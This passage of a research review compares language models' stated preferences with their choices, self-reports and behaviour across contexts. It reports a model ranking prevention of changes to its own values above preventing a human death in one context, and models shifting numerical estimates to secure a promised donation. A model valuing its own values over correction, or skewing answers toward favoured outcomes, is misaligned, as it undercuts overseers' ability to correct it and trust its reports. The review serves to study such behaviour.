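| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.9 | 60% |
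| Mistral 7B | 11.1 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 55% |

The two small open models show the weakest link between ratings and choices, but Llama's ratings were also unusually noisy. When it was asked to rate a task again, its rating changed by 16 points on average, compared with about 5 for the other models. Noise in the ratings flattens the slope even if the preferences drive the choices perfectly. The table covers only five models from four families, so it can't show a trend with size.

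The match may also reflect ability more than motivation. The tasks included counting to a billion, physical actions that a language model cannot perform, and requests it should refuse. A model that recognises such a task will probably rate it low and avoid it, even if the model has no likes or dislikes. The same problem affects the study's correlation of 0.33 between a task's rating and how well the model did it. Repeating the analysis with only feasible and permitted tasks would help separate ability from motivation.

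Nahum and colleagues also found that prompts affected models' choices differently from their effort. When promised $1,000 for one of the two tasks, models chose it 81% of the time on average, up from 50%. When told a task was futile, they chose it 12.5% of the time. When the models did the tasks, discouraging prompts reliably reduced their effort but encouraging ones had mixed effects, the same asymmetry as in the writing competition.

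Preferences can even influence choices that are supposed to ignore them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities and later pick between two of them at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. When the model could look up the exact time as a source of randomness, the correlation fell only to 0.53, partly because the model often decided how to interpret the number after seeing it. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14.

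This is better evidence of a link than a match between two questions about preferences, because the instruction gave the model no reason to consult its preferences. The ratings could still reflect what the model considers good for the friends. Betley and colleagues found that the models' ratings of their own preferences usually explained the picks better than their ratings of what was good for the user, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to show which one guided the picks.

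In another of their experiments, a user promised to donate to a good cause if the model's estimate of some quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, fell on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates shifted towards that side. The set-up resembles the writing competition, except that a model can secure the donation by changing a number instead of writing better. In an exploratory experiment, effort on a money transfer was also higher when a model favoured the recipient, which goes against the null result on effort.

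More recent models were generally less biased, so these effects don't simply grow with capability. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias in the random picks when they reasoned at maximum length. A model that is better at following the instruction to pick randomly will show less of its preferences, even if they are just as strong.

Preferences inferred from behaviour can also differ from those a model reports. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight three models gave to the environment. The weight was high when the researchers asked the models directly but close to zero when they inferred it from a game about sharing a common resource. Some of the gap may arise because players with different preferences can make the same moves in such a game.

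### When models may answer "equal" or "depends"

The match between stated and revealed preferences also depends on which answers a model is allowed to give. Mahajan and colleagues tested 24 models and ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways. The stated ranking came from direct comparisons between values. The revealed ranking came from 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served certain values, and choosing an action counted as a win for those values. The models often gave neutral answers when they could, and the researchers left these out of both rankings.

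| Neutral answers allowed | Match between the two rankings | Correlation of the match with capability (16 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| In stated preferences only | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| In both | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions removes comparisons on which the model has no clear preference, so the remaining answers predict its choices better. The low match in the last row doesn't necessarily mean that models contradict themselves, because if a model gives neutral answers to 98% of the dilemmas, only 60 decisive answers remain to rank 16 values. The one positive trend with capability is also uncertain, since it appears in the rank correlation but the ordinary correlation of 0.42 was not significant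 (p = 0.11).

Forced choice can make a slight preference look like a firm one, especially at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. Mahajan and colleagues used this setting, and the writing experiment used it to measure utilities. The table shows two invented models that prefer X to Y only slightly and differ in how strongly they favour the letter A.

| | Small model | Large model |
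|---|---|---|
| True preference for X | 55% | 55% |
| Factor by which standing under A multiplies an option's odds | 3 | 1.1 |
| Answers for X at temperature 1, averaged over both orders | 54% | 55% |
| Answers for X at temperature 0, averaged over both orders | 50% | 100% |

At temperature 0, the small model always picks A, so it seems indifferent. The large model has a weaker letter bias, so even a slight preference for X makes it pick X in both orders and seem completely certain. *Utility Engineering* largely avoids this exaggeration by sampling at temperature 1. Adding a neutral option such as "depends" might show that both models are close to indifferent, though a model may also choose it because training has made it avoid controversy.

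Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking and telling it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. If the stated values guided the choices, this should have brought the two rankings closer. A few small models improved modestly, but many others got worse, including all the Claude models. However, applying 16 priorities in strict order is difficult, so the failure may reflect the models' ability to follow instructions as much as their values.

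### A questionnaire written for language models

Human personality tests may predict models' behaviour poorly because they ask about the wrong traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tests this with 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing requests or adding unrequested background. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis of the 240 rating-scale items produced five traits, each measured with a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of at least 0.93.

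The models also answered 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. Three language models judged all 2,500 responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

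The result for guardedness is the most informative. People and model judges largely agreed about which models were cautious, but the models' self-descriptions did not predict those judgements. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it far more guarded. Self-descriptions predicted verbosity better, although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and how wordy models said they were correlated only weakly (0.12) with how many words they wrote.

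With 25 models, the estimates for single traits are very uncertain. The average across traits is more certain, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18, but it is based on only 20 requests. Question format may also contribute to the gap between what models say and what they do. Rating-scale items and scenario questions about the same tendencies ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

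For responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Researchers running an automated study without human raters would have concluded that models describe this trait fairly well.

Contreras found no statistically significant differences between the self-descriptions of small, medium and large models after correcting for multiple tests. The comparison did not measure how accurate those self-descriptions were, and each group contained few models.

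### The same choice inside a news article or a Reddit post

Models usually express preferences in the course of some other task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version of the *Utility Engineering* study with five models and 50 outcomes. The models made each choice while supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. They could reason briefly before answering.

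The order of the outcomes stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and exchange rates changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Noise also widens this gap, because it compares extremes. Between two typical contexts, the rate changed by a factor of 1.55.

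Some changes between contexts affect conclusions about safety. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

The study also compared the effects of context, rewording and temperature, using questions about which of two countries has, for example, better "vibes" or a longer life expectancy. For Llama-3.3-70B, context changed the answers significantly in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording and 5% for temperature. The wording checks in *Utility Engineering* therefore covered only a minor source of variation. However, a Reddit post may lead a model to write what Reddit users would say, and Trhlik and colleagues did not separate this effect from changes in preference.

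They also report that sensitivity to context seems to grow with capability. The next table gives their results for the 50 outcomes.

| Model | Comparisons with a significant change in rank | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0% | 2.7 places |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 1.5 places |
| Mistral Small 4 | 17.6% | 2.9 places |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.4% | 3.0 places |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.0% | 2.6 places |

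Claude had nearly three times as many significant changes as the smallest Llama, but its average change was no larger. Less noise in Claude's answers could explain this, as in the tests with dollar valuations. Noise also moves outcomes up and down the ranking, so some of the smallest Llama's 2.7-place change may not come from the change in context. Splitting each model's answers within one context in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much movement to expect from noise alone.
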